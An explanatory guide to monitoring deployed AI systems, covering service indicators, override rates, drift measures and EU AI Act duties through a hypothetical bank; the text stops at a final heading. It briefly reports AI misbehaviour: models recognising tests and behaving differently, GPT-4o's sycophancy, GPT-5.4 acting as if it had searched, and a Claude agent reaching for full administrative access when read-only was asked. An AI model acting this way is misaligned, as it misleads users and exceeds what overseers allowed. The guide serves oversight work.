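# Monitoring metrics for deployed AI systems: what operators, engineers and regulators track, and how alerts are set

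## How a deployed AI system is monitored, and for whom

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring it while people use it, so that someone can notice when it stops working properly and decide what to do. Some systems predict or classify, like a model that scores loan applications. Others generate text, like a customer-service assistant that runs on a language model. Agents also carry out tasks with software tools.

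Part of the practice comes from software operations, where engineers have long tracked whether a service is up, how fast it responds and how often it returns an error. AI systems need those measurements too, but the measurements don't detect the characteristic failure of these systems, in which a model stays available and returns output in the correct format while its answers get steadily worse. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources. Because no error message appears, somebody has to measure the quality of the answers directly.

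### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Even after extensive testing before release, developers still need to measure how often faults occur in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives three reasons why the usual tests are a poor guide to this rate. Test suites cover fewer situations than real users produce. Testers pick prompts that are difficult or likely to provoke a failure, which suits stress-testing but distorts any estimate of a rate. Models can also often recognise a test, and may then behave differently. When the team asked a model to sort transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from every group of traditional tests, and about 5% of real conversations.

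Their own method takes recent real conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those types of misbehaviour, the new method was right 92% of the time, while the standard prompts were right 54% of the time, close to chance.

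Better testing before release still leaves a good deal to find out afterwards. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a fault in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The rate in use was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the live system, which engineers can reduce. Variation over time is harder to reduce. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, they found that the rate varied more during the life of one model than between one release and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions complicate that comparison, but if it holds even roughly, a rate measured before release goes out of date even when the model stays the same.

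Tests can also miss rare failures. A fault that occurs in one case in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a model that gives only safe answers in a small trial but reveals dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. The paper's method extrapolates from test results to as many as 1,000 times more queries, which helps testers anticipate rare failures of kinds they already know to look for.

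Some faults appear only after testing ends, because providers keep changing the software around a model. In March and April 2026, three such changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, work worse for some users. One was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, which left the model forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, automated tests and internal use by staff.

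### From a log entry to a report

A hypothetical bank runs two AI systems, a lending model that scores 10,000 loan applications a day and an assistant that handles 10,000 customer conversations a day. One measurement on the lending model is enough to show how monitoring works from end to end.

For every application, the software logs the time, the data it received, the model version and the score. From many entries the bank computes an indicator, which is a measurement with an expected range and a known meaning when it leaves that range. The indicator here is the share of applications each hour that reach the model with no income figure. The bank compares this share with a baseline, a reference period or dataset. Its baseline is the previous three months, when about 2% of applications lacked the figure. The bank has set the threshold, the value at which it wants an alert, at 5%.

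One morning the share reaches 12%. A monitor, which is an automated check such as a rule, a statistical test or a second model, raises an alert. An alert notifies a named person that something needs checking, before anyone has established that anything is wrong. The duty manager in the lending department opens a few applications, sees that the applicants did enter their income, and sends all affected cases to human loan officers. Engineers trace the problem to an overnight update that renamed a field in the web form, correct it, and score the affected applications again. Somebody records when the fault began and ended and how many applicants it affected. If the harm legally counts as a serious incident, a report also goes to a public authority.

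Naveed and colleagues divide the work leading up to the repair into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. In the sources they reviewed, software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people choose the metrics and do most of the investigating. People therefore make much of the judgement before logging starts. If the bank had taken its baseline from a week when the form was already broken, 12% would have looked normal. Many monitoring products are on sale, but it is less clear how well monitoring works in practice. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

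The bank can read the income indicator at once, but many of the most important measurements depend on ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome for a case. For a loan, that is whether the borrower repays, which the bank learns months or years later, and never learns for the people it turned down. So operators often monitor for drift instead, which is a change over time in the inputs, the outputs, or the relation between inputs and correct answers. They can detect drift in the inputs or outputs without ground truth, but Naveed and colleagues caution that a shift in what a model predicts does not by itself show that the predictions have become less accurate.

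### What there is to monitor

The broadest attempt to categorize the monitoring of deployed AI systems is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 attendees. Reviewers grouped the workshop statements and excerpts from the papers by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table apply these categories to the bank.

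| Category | Question in NIST AI 800-4 | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of approved borrowers who later miss payments |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Time the assistant takes to reply |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | How often loan officers overrule a score |
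| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to make the assistant reveal another customer's data |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Share of refused applicants who receive the required explanation |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Change in access to credit across districts over several years |

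Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The exercise also records what practitioners and researchers talked about, which may differ from what goes wrong most often. Operational and compliance monitoring took up smaller shares of both the workshops and the literature. Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the papers, and the team suggests this may be because research has neglected them.

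Under functionality they list "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as a gap, meaning an area that is under-explored or gets too little attention. The support for this is thin, only a few remarks from people at the workshops. One asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and attendees wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. But the gap matters, because the bank's 12% can't be interpreted without the 2% and the 5%, and no alert can go out until somebody has chosen them.

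### Three groups, three speeds

Operators are the people or organisation running an AI system in daily use, like the bank's lending department. They decide within minutes whether to accept a score, pass a conversation to a colleague or switch the assistant off. For that they need a few current indicators, each tied to an action they have the authority to take, and they can usually act before anyone knows the cause of a problem. The EU's AI Act uses the word more broadly. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The Act calls an organisation in the bank's position a "deployer". A provider is the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the bank may well have bought its assistant from one.

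Engineers build, maintain and repair the system, either at the provider or in-house. They need enough detail to find a cause and fix it, which takes hours to weeks. In a hard case in 2025, three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong type of server on 5 August. A routine change on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out across platforms on 18 September.

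Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It had logs and a rough indicator, but no threshold that separated a bad week from an ordinary one. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which slowed the search for the cause. By its own account, Anthropic had the same difficulty with user reports in March 2026, in the Claude Code case.

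In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update had done well in tests and trial users had liked it, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for this behaviour, known as sycophancy. The rollout ended on a Friday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday were sure there was a problem. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its longer explanation that Friday.

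Regulators are public authorities that supervise AI systems or the sector in which people use them. They decide whether a system may stay in use, and on what conditions. They may need to respond to a serious incident within days, while ordinary supervision runs for years. Regulators seldom see logs or live indicators, so they depend on what providers and operators give them. In the EU, this information draws on post-market monitoring, in which a provider systematically collects and analyses data on a system in use. A participant in the NIST workshops asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?"

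### What one alert is worth

Suppose about 10 of the 10,000 daily cases in each of the bank's two systems contain a serious error, such as a score calculated from another person's data or an assistant's answer that gives the wrong interest rate. For each system, the bank runs a monitor that flags 90% of the cases with a serious error and 1% of the rest. On an average day, each monitor produces the following result.

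| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Four terms describe these numbers. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly of the kind the monitor looks for, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of true problems that the monitor flags, 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be true problems, and here it is 9 out of about 109, or roughly 8%. The first three determine the fourth:

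precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With the bank's figures this is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 0.083.

The monitor has 90% recall but only 8% precision, almost entirely because serious errors are rare. Harmless cases outnumber them by 999 to 1, so a 1% false alarm rate produces about ten false alarms for every serious error. If serious errors were ten times as common, the same monitor would reach a precision of about 48%. At the bank's base rate, perfect recall would raise precision only to about 9%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to about 15%. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging the monitor, because it classifies 99.0% of cases correctly, while a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.9% correctly.

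The bank would have to estimate the figure of 10 errors a day by having people check randomly chosen cases. A sample of 1,000 would contain one serious error on average.

How useful the 109 alerts are also depends on who receives them. About 11 in every 12 are false, which is a problem for the duty manager because people learn to stop looking closely after a long run of false alarms. This is known as alert fatigue. An engineer can learn from the daily count without opening any alerts. Chance alone would move the count by only about ten either way, so a jump to 200 would mean that something had changed. A regulator may care more about the one error a day that the monitor misses, which adds up to about 365 a year in each system.

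## What operators need to see while the system runs

The duty manager at the bank can let a running system carry on, send cases to people, restrict what it handles, or switch it off. An indicator belongs on the manager's screen if it helps with that choice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight from a research seminar, says that overseers must also have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They need the authority and skill to act, and an action they can take at that moment. Without these, an organisation makes somebody responsible for harm that they cannot prevent. When the paper's team filled in its documentation template for a hiring system, it found that each of two designated overseers might leave the job to the other.

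### Service

Service indicators need no ground truth, so operators can read them within minutes. The bank follows five for its customer assistant.

| Indicator | How the bank computes it | What a change may mean | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Conversations started per hour, against the same hour in earlier weeks | Fall: customers cannot reach the assistant. Rise: a busy day, software sending repeats, an attack | Tries the assistant as a customer would; adds capacity or blocks repeats |
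| Response time | Time from a customer's message to the full reply | Rise: overload or a fault in a connected system. Sudden fall: replies cut short | Reads some replies, then calls the engineers |
| Queue | Customers waiting for a person, and the longest wait | Rise: too few staff, or more referrals. Fall: quicker staff, or referrals getting lost | Moves staff; checks that referrals arrive |
| Uptime | Share of requests that get a valid reply | Fall: an outage or a faulty update | Switches to the manual procedure |
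| Cost per case | All spending, including staff time, divided by conversations resolved | Rise: longer replies, repeated attempts, more referrals. Fall: a cheaper model, or less staff time per case | Finds which part of the cost moved |

An average response time can hide long waits. If 94 of 100 replies take two seconds and the other six take a minute, the average is 5.5 seconds. Operators therefore also track the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of replies arrive, which here is a minute. They can measure uptime as the share of minutes the system is working or the share of requests it answers. Measured in minutes, a 99.9% target allows 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month. Only the share of requests reflects that an outage at noon affects far more customers than one at three in the morning.

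Naveed and colleagues separate the speed and cost of the model from those of the whole application. A model may reply in one second while the customer waits thirty seconds for the software to look up an account. Engineers need both figures to find the slow part, but the operator needs the one the customer experiences. Operators likewise need the cost of the whole application. Suppose the model costs €0.10 per conversation, the assistant refers 10% of conversations to staff, and each referral takes €6 of staff time. The average cost per conversation is then €0.70. If referrals rise to 15%, it rises to €1.00, although the model's cost is unchanged.

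### The override rate

All five service indicators can look normal while staff keep passing along wrong decisions, so operators also have to measure what people do with the output. The most common measure is the override rate, the share of reviewed recommendations that staff reject. If the bank's loan officers decide 400 borderline applications a day and reject the model's recommendation on 20 of them, the override rate is 5%.

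When a bank's loan officers rarely override a model, the model may be nearly always right, or the officers may approve almost anything. A rise in overrides is just as hard to interpret, since the model may have got worse, the officers may have become more careful, or the bank may have changed its lending policy without updating the model. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most requests probably concerned safe, routine commands, so a high rate is to be expected. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, and Anthropic suspects that many people were approving the requests by reflex.

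A high override rate does not necessarily show that staff are catching bad recommendations either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased system. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system gave it. A bank that saw its staff override 45% of recommendations might conclude that they were checking the advice carefully, even if they followed a biased system as often as a fair one. The European Commission (2025) reported that the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. The overseers did not reduce it on their own.

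The bank can resolve the ambiguity by mixing in cases whose correct answer it already knows. Each working day for a month it adds five old applications to the officers' queue, 100 in all, each with a recommendation that is known to be wrong. It also adds some with correct recommendations. The added cases look like any others, and the software removes them before a decision reaches a customer. The bank can now assess the officers as it would a monitor, by their recall on the wrong recommendations and their false alarm rate on the correct ones, here 1%. From these the bank can estimate how often the model is wrong on ordinary cases:

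model error rate = (override rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

The table compares two possible results of the test. In both, the override rate on ordinary cases is 5%.

| | Officers catch 90 of the 100 | Officers catch 25 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated model error rate | 0.04 ÷ 0.89 = 4.5% | 0.04 ÷ 0.24 = 16.7% |
| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 reviewed | 45 | 167 |
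| Of these, rejected by the officers | 40 | 42 |
| Of these, accepted by the officers | 5 | 125 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 10 | 8 |
| Total overrides | 50 | 50 |

A recommendation counts as "wrong" here if a careful second reading would reverse it. Such mistakes are more common than the serious errors in the previous section, and they are most common among borderline applications. In the situation shown in the left-hand column, the duty manager can leave the arrangement alone. In the right-hand column, 25 times as many mistakes get through. The manager should then recheck a sample of last month's decisions, find out why the officers are missing so much, and have them decide without recommendations until engineers have examined the model.

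With only 100 test cases, the estimates are rough. If 25 are caught, the true recall could be about 18% to 34%, which puts the model's error rate between about 12% and 24%. That is precise enough to tell the two situations apart. A more serious weakness is that the test cases must be as hard to spot as real errors, so it is better for the bank to reuse mistakes the model has actually made than to invent obvious ones. The bank can use the same technique to test an automated monitor.

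### How well people catch wrong recommendations

Researchers have run several studies like this in the past two years, and in most of them people missed a large share of the errors.

In the largest study, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for coding sessions. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also making the case for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

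In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. They were told that the supplied tests covered only basic functions, which gave them more reason to check the code closely. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the tests did not detect. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the tasks where they failed to do so, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. A bank would therefore learn little by asking officers how sure they are. Skilled programmers caught more defects than beginners, but frequent users of agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

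Seeing a system fail may make people more alert only briefly. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task immediately before it had a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The samples are small and come from one laboratory, but the results give the bank a reason to spread its test cases over the month.

AI can still improve people's decisions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a system that cited medical sources. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the system's and abandoned 23 right ones. Because they had recorded their own answers first, the researchers could measure separately how often physicians accepted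 good advice and how often they resisted bad advice, which an override rate combines. Physicians switched in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and the system was right, and kept their answer in 64.6% of cases where they were right and the system was wrong. They kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the system's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. At the bank, a more persuasive explanation beside each score could therefore lower the override rate without the scores improving.

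The harm from following advice also depends on how often the advice is wrong. In a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) counts 477 that went from wrong to right with the AI's help, 32 that lost accuracy, and 12 in which a pathologist adopted the AI's error. When an AI is mostly right, there are few errors to adopt, so the low figure is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 AI-supported assessments, they changed their minds about whether the share passed a 25% cut-off, correctly 29 times and wrongly 38 times. Time pressure did not make the wrong changes more frequent, but it made them more severe.

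### Review time, referrals and complaints

Review time per case is the time from opening a case to deciding it. The median is a better summary than the average, which is distorted when an officer goes to lunch with a case open. The bank also tracks the share of approvals that take less than a minimum time, such as one minute. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Part of that gap is time spent fixing the defect once it was found, so the gap overstates how well speed predicts a miss.

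A falling review time can also be a good sign. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an assistant that checks debt cases against legal requirements and links each finding to a passage in the file. With it, 66 law students were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. The paper also includes an example of a review time that is plainly too short. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements in files of about 55 pages, while the trained assistants who annotated cases for the study took 14.1 minutes. The bank could likewise time some careful reviews, and reduce each officer's caseload when the usual review time falls far below the time those took.

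The referral rate is the share of cases that go to a person. The bank counts conversations the assistant hands over separately from those in which the customer asks for a human, because only an increase in these requests suggests that customers are losing patience. A fall in either count may mean that the assistant has improved or that it is failing to hand over cases that need a person. To find out which, the operator checks how many customers phone about the same matter within a week.

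Referrals take staff time, and systems with similar accuracy can need very different numbers of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At 10,000 conversations a day, the bank's staff would have 960 more to review with the first system. Referring doubtful cases can still help. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judged 63% of cases correctly on their own and 53% with inaccurate AI advice, but 62% when the AI withheld its uncertain predictions. Withholding them also led to more missed diagnoses.

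The bank tracks complaints per 1,000 cases, the share of refused applicants who appeal, and the share of appeals that succeed. If a larger share of appeals succeeds, the operator looks for other refusals with the same feature and reopens them, including those nobody appealed. A low number of complaints is weak evidence that the system is working well, because people may not contest wrong decisions. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases that creditors had won by default and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum.

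### Approving, interrupting and taking over from agents

People can approve each of an agent's actions in advance, or let it work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used millions of interactions to study which approach people choose in Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns (the agent's work between one user message and the next) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. An operator who saw only the first trend might conclude that experienced users had stopped paying attention. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign that these users supervise differently, though they may also be attempting harder tasks, where more goes wrong.

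Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user wanted to do the next step personally, and in a further 7%, the user had received enough help to go on alone. Operators should distinguish these takeovers from corrections, because a takeover, unlike a correction, may not indicate a fault in the agent's work.

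Interruptions are also only a small part of how people correct an agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who agreed to share them. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they replied with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. An operator who counted only interruptions would miss about ten in every eleven objections. Users kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly all of it, compared with 56% where they wrote some themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share may reflect better code or less scrutiny. This is the same ambiguity as in the override rate.

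In other settings, agents stop for people much sooner. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A person who has time can check each stage of a run that short. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 25.2% of the software practitioners surveyed said their attention to their agents was limited or had declined.

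### Use outside the intended purpose

Even careful reviewers have trouble when a system handles cases it was never meant for. The bank's lending model is for personal loans to people with a salary. A simple rule checks each application against that description, and on a normal day about 50 applications, or 0.5%, fall outside it. For the assistant, a second model labels the topic of each conversation, and staff check a sample of the labels. The bank also compares each system's actual users with the list of people who are supposed to use it.

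Suppose the bank advertises loans to the self-employed, and the share of unsuitable applications rises to 4%, or 400 a day. The model's scores for these applicants may be wrong, and it could take months for the errors to appear as drift in its results. So the duty manager sends the applications to loan officers and asks the engineers whether the model can be extended. But the officers already handle 400 cases a day, and another 350 will either lengthen the queue or cut the time per case by nearly half. The manager has to watch review time along with the new indicator, and may need to pause the advertising.

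This indicator may fall because customers have understood what the system is for, because a change to the form has disabled the rule, or because the unsuitable use has moved elsewhere. Participants in the NIST workshops said they did not know which staff were using which systems, including on personal devices. Rao and colleagues list this as an obstacle to monitoring. The bank could not tell from its own logs, for example, that an officer had pasted an applicant's details into a private chatbot account.

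For agents, the equivalent is an attempt to go beyond their assigned task. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check, which Anthropic made the default for many of its customers in August 2026, blocked the attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. At Gusto, which uses the check, about 10% of sessions include a block. Someone has to read a sample of these sessions to learn whether the agent is overreaching or the check is too strict.

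### Duties of deployers under Article 26

Much of this will become a legal duty for banks in the EU. The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and its duties for such systems apply from 2 December 2027, after a postponement in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must use and monitor a high-risk system in line with the provider's instructions. Where they control the input data, they must also ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The 400 self-employed applicants would raise both issues, because the instructions cover only people with a salary.

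Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article sets no minimum override rate or review time. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned in June 2026 that many companies offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It would look for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, a way to escalate problems, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. The results of the bank's test with known errors would be useful evidence of competence, but a 5% override rate would not.

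A deployer must stop using a system, even without proof of harm, if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as the Act defines it. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The formal report has separate deadlines. The bank therefore has to decide in advance which readings would be reason to suspend the lending model, and who may switch it off at a weekend.

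A financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law counts as having met the monitoring duty. The wording mentions only monitoring, so this exception may not cover the duties to inform and suspend.

Deployers must keep any automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. Six months is too short for a lending model, because the bank would learn of many defaults only after deleting the record of what the model recommended and what the officer did about it.

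## What engineers measure in models that predict or classify

When the duty manager reports a problem with the lending model, the engineers have to find out whether the data, the model or a change in the applicants caused it. They check the data first because data faults are common and simple rules can find them within minutes, long before anyone knows which borrowers will repay.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Data faults were the main kind of failure and came up in six of the seven groups. One team found after a few months that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data. Another noticed only that its model was handling far fewer requests, and traced the drop to an input that had stopped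 arriving from another system. These are participants' own accounts, which the researchers did not compare with incident records.

### Data checks

The lending model combines the application form with records from a credit bureau, a company that collects data on people's debts. The bank runs six checks on these inputs.

| Check | What the bank computes | Example of a fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
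| Missing values | Share of applications without an income figure | A renamed field in the web form |
| Failed lookups | Share of applicants for whom the software finds no credit record | A new format for customer numbers, which empties every credit field at once |
| Range | Share of applicants with an age outside 18 to 100 | Two fields in the wrong order |
| Freshness | Age of the credit records at the moment of scoring | A nightly update that did not run |
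| Format and meaning | Whether the same raw input still produces the same value | Monthly income where the model expects yearly income |
| Volume | Applications scored, against applications received | A filter that drops valid cases |

Software often replaces a missing value with zero or an average before the model runs, so engineers have to count the missing values before that step. Otherwise the model receives a plausible number and nobody sees that anything was missing. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service where a failed lookup sets customers' listening activity to zero, which makes active customers look as if they are about to cancel.

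A range check misses wrong values within the range, so an income of €3,000 passes whether it is monthly or yearly. To catch such errors, engineers run the same raw inputs through the old and new versions of the software and compare the results. Out-of-date records are just as hard to spot, because last week's credit records look normal but lack any loans taken out since. The bank therefore logs the age of the records with each score.

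Where engineers check the data also matters. In the focus groups, data engineers usually tested the stored tables, while the engineers responsible for the model monitored the values it received. Some faults, such as a failed connection between the tables and the model, appeared only in those values.

### Two measures of drift

Fixed rules miss a change in which every single value is plausible but the mix of values has moved. To find it, engineers compare the current distribution of an input with the baseline. In finance they most often use the population stability index (PSI). *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) sets out the usual method, which divides the baseline into bands that each hold the same share of cases and then adds up one term per band:

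PSI = sum over all bands of (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share ÷ baseline share)

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative, and the index is zero only if every share is unchanged. The table shows the calculation for the incomes of the bank's applicants, excluding those without an income figure. The last two columns add up the shares from the lowest band upwards.

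| Yearly income | Baseline share | Share this week | Term in the PSI | Baseline, running total | This week, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €22,000 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln 1.5 = 0.041 | 20% | 30% |
| €22,000 to €30,000 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 × ln 1.25 = 0.011 | 40% | 55% |
| €30,000 to €40,000 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 60% | 75% |
| €40,000 to €55,000 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 × ln 0.75 = 0.014 | 80% | 90% |
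| Over €55,000 | 20% | 10% | −0.10 × ln 0.5 = 0.069 | 100% | 100% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 | | |

*Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data quality measures for medical AI, gives the common rule of thumb that an index below 0.1 means a very slight change, 0.1 to 0.2 a minor change, and more than 0.2 a significant one. The bank's index of 0.135 would count as a minor change.

The rule is a convention and can mislead. In the web form fault from the first section, the share of applications without an income figure rose from 2% to 12%. If the bank gives missing incomes their own band and the other bands shrink in proportion, the index is 0.19, still "minor", although about 1,000 more applications a day lack an income figure. The plain check on missing values, by contrast, raises an alert within the hour.

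Small bands can inflate the population stability index. A band that grows from 0.5% of applicants to 5% adds 0.10 to the index by itself, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one such band can dominate the total. The paper's alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69) but reacts less to real changes. The paper also derives a standard error for the index, which the rule of thumb lacks. A fixed cut-off can cause false alarms in small groups because, with five bands and a very large baseline, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.04 for 100 applicants, compared with 0.0004 for 10,000.

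The other widely used measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, needs no bands. For any income x, let F(x) be the share of applicants who earn x or less. The distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

KS distance = largest value, over all x, of |F(x) this week − F(x) in the baseline|

The largest gap between the running totals in the table is 15 percentage points, so the distance is at least 0.15. It may be slightly more, because the full calculation uses every income, not just the edges of the bands. The distance is less sensitive than the PSI to changes at the extremes. If the highest earners grow from 0.5% to 5% of applicants, the distance reaches only 0.045. It also requires values with a natural order, so the bank uses the PSI for categories such as type of employment.

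### Drift and the quality of decisions

Researchers write the three kinds of drift as changes in probability distributions, where X is the inputs, Ŷ is the model's output and Y is the correct answer.

| Change | At the bank | Visible without ground truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift, P(X) | More applicants have low incomes | Yes |
| Output drift, P(Ŷ) | The model approves 50% of applicants instead of 60% | Yes |
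| Changed relation between inputs and correct answers, P(Y given X), or concept drift | After interest rates rise, people with the same income and debts default more often | No |

In six of the seven focus groups, teams mainly watched for output drift, since a fault almost anywhere upstream can change the model's output. One team expected its model to put about 5% of cases in the class it was looking for. The team treated a jump to 20% as proof that something was wrong with either the model or the population, but could not tell which from the output.

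Input drift, like output drift, need not make decisions worse. If the lending model is accurate for low-income applicants, an influx of them leads it to refuse more people, but the loans it approves perform as before. Even a real fault may do little damage. In a 2026 paper, Leest and colleagues introduced five faults into twelve weeks of real data from a music service and tracked a model that predicts cancellations. In week 6, the lookup of customer profiles failed for a large share of customers, but repairing it would have improved the model little. A changed table of payment types was doing more harm. In week 12, refreshing the out-of-date activity data would even have lowered the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, because recall would have fallen by more than precision rose.

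Performance can also fall while every drift measure stays at zero. Suppose interest rates rise and the bank's applicants have the same incomes, debts and jobs as before. The model receives the same inputs and produces the same scores, but more of the borrowers default. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this with about 590,000 card transactions and simulated drift. A combination of indicators that needed no ground truth detected input drift in every test, but it never detected concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, when the inputs stayed the same. It could not have, because nothing it measured had changed. Fraudsters exploit this by making their transactions look like ordinary ones. Only two of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed monitor concept drift.

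### Waiting for the right answers

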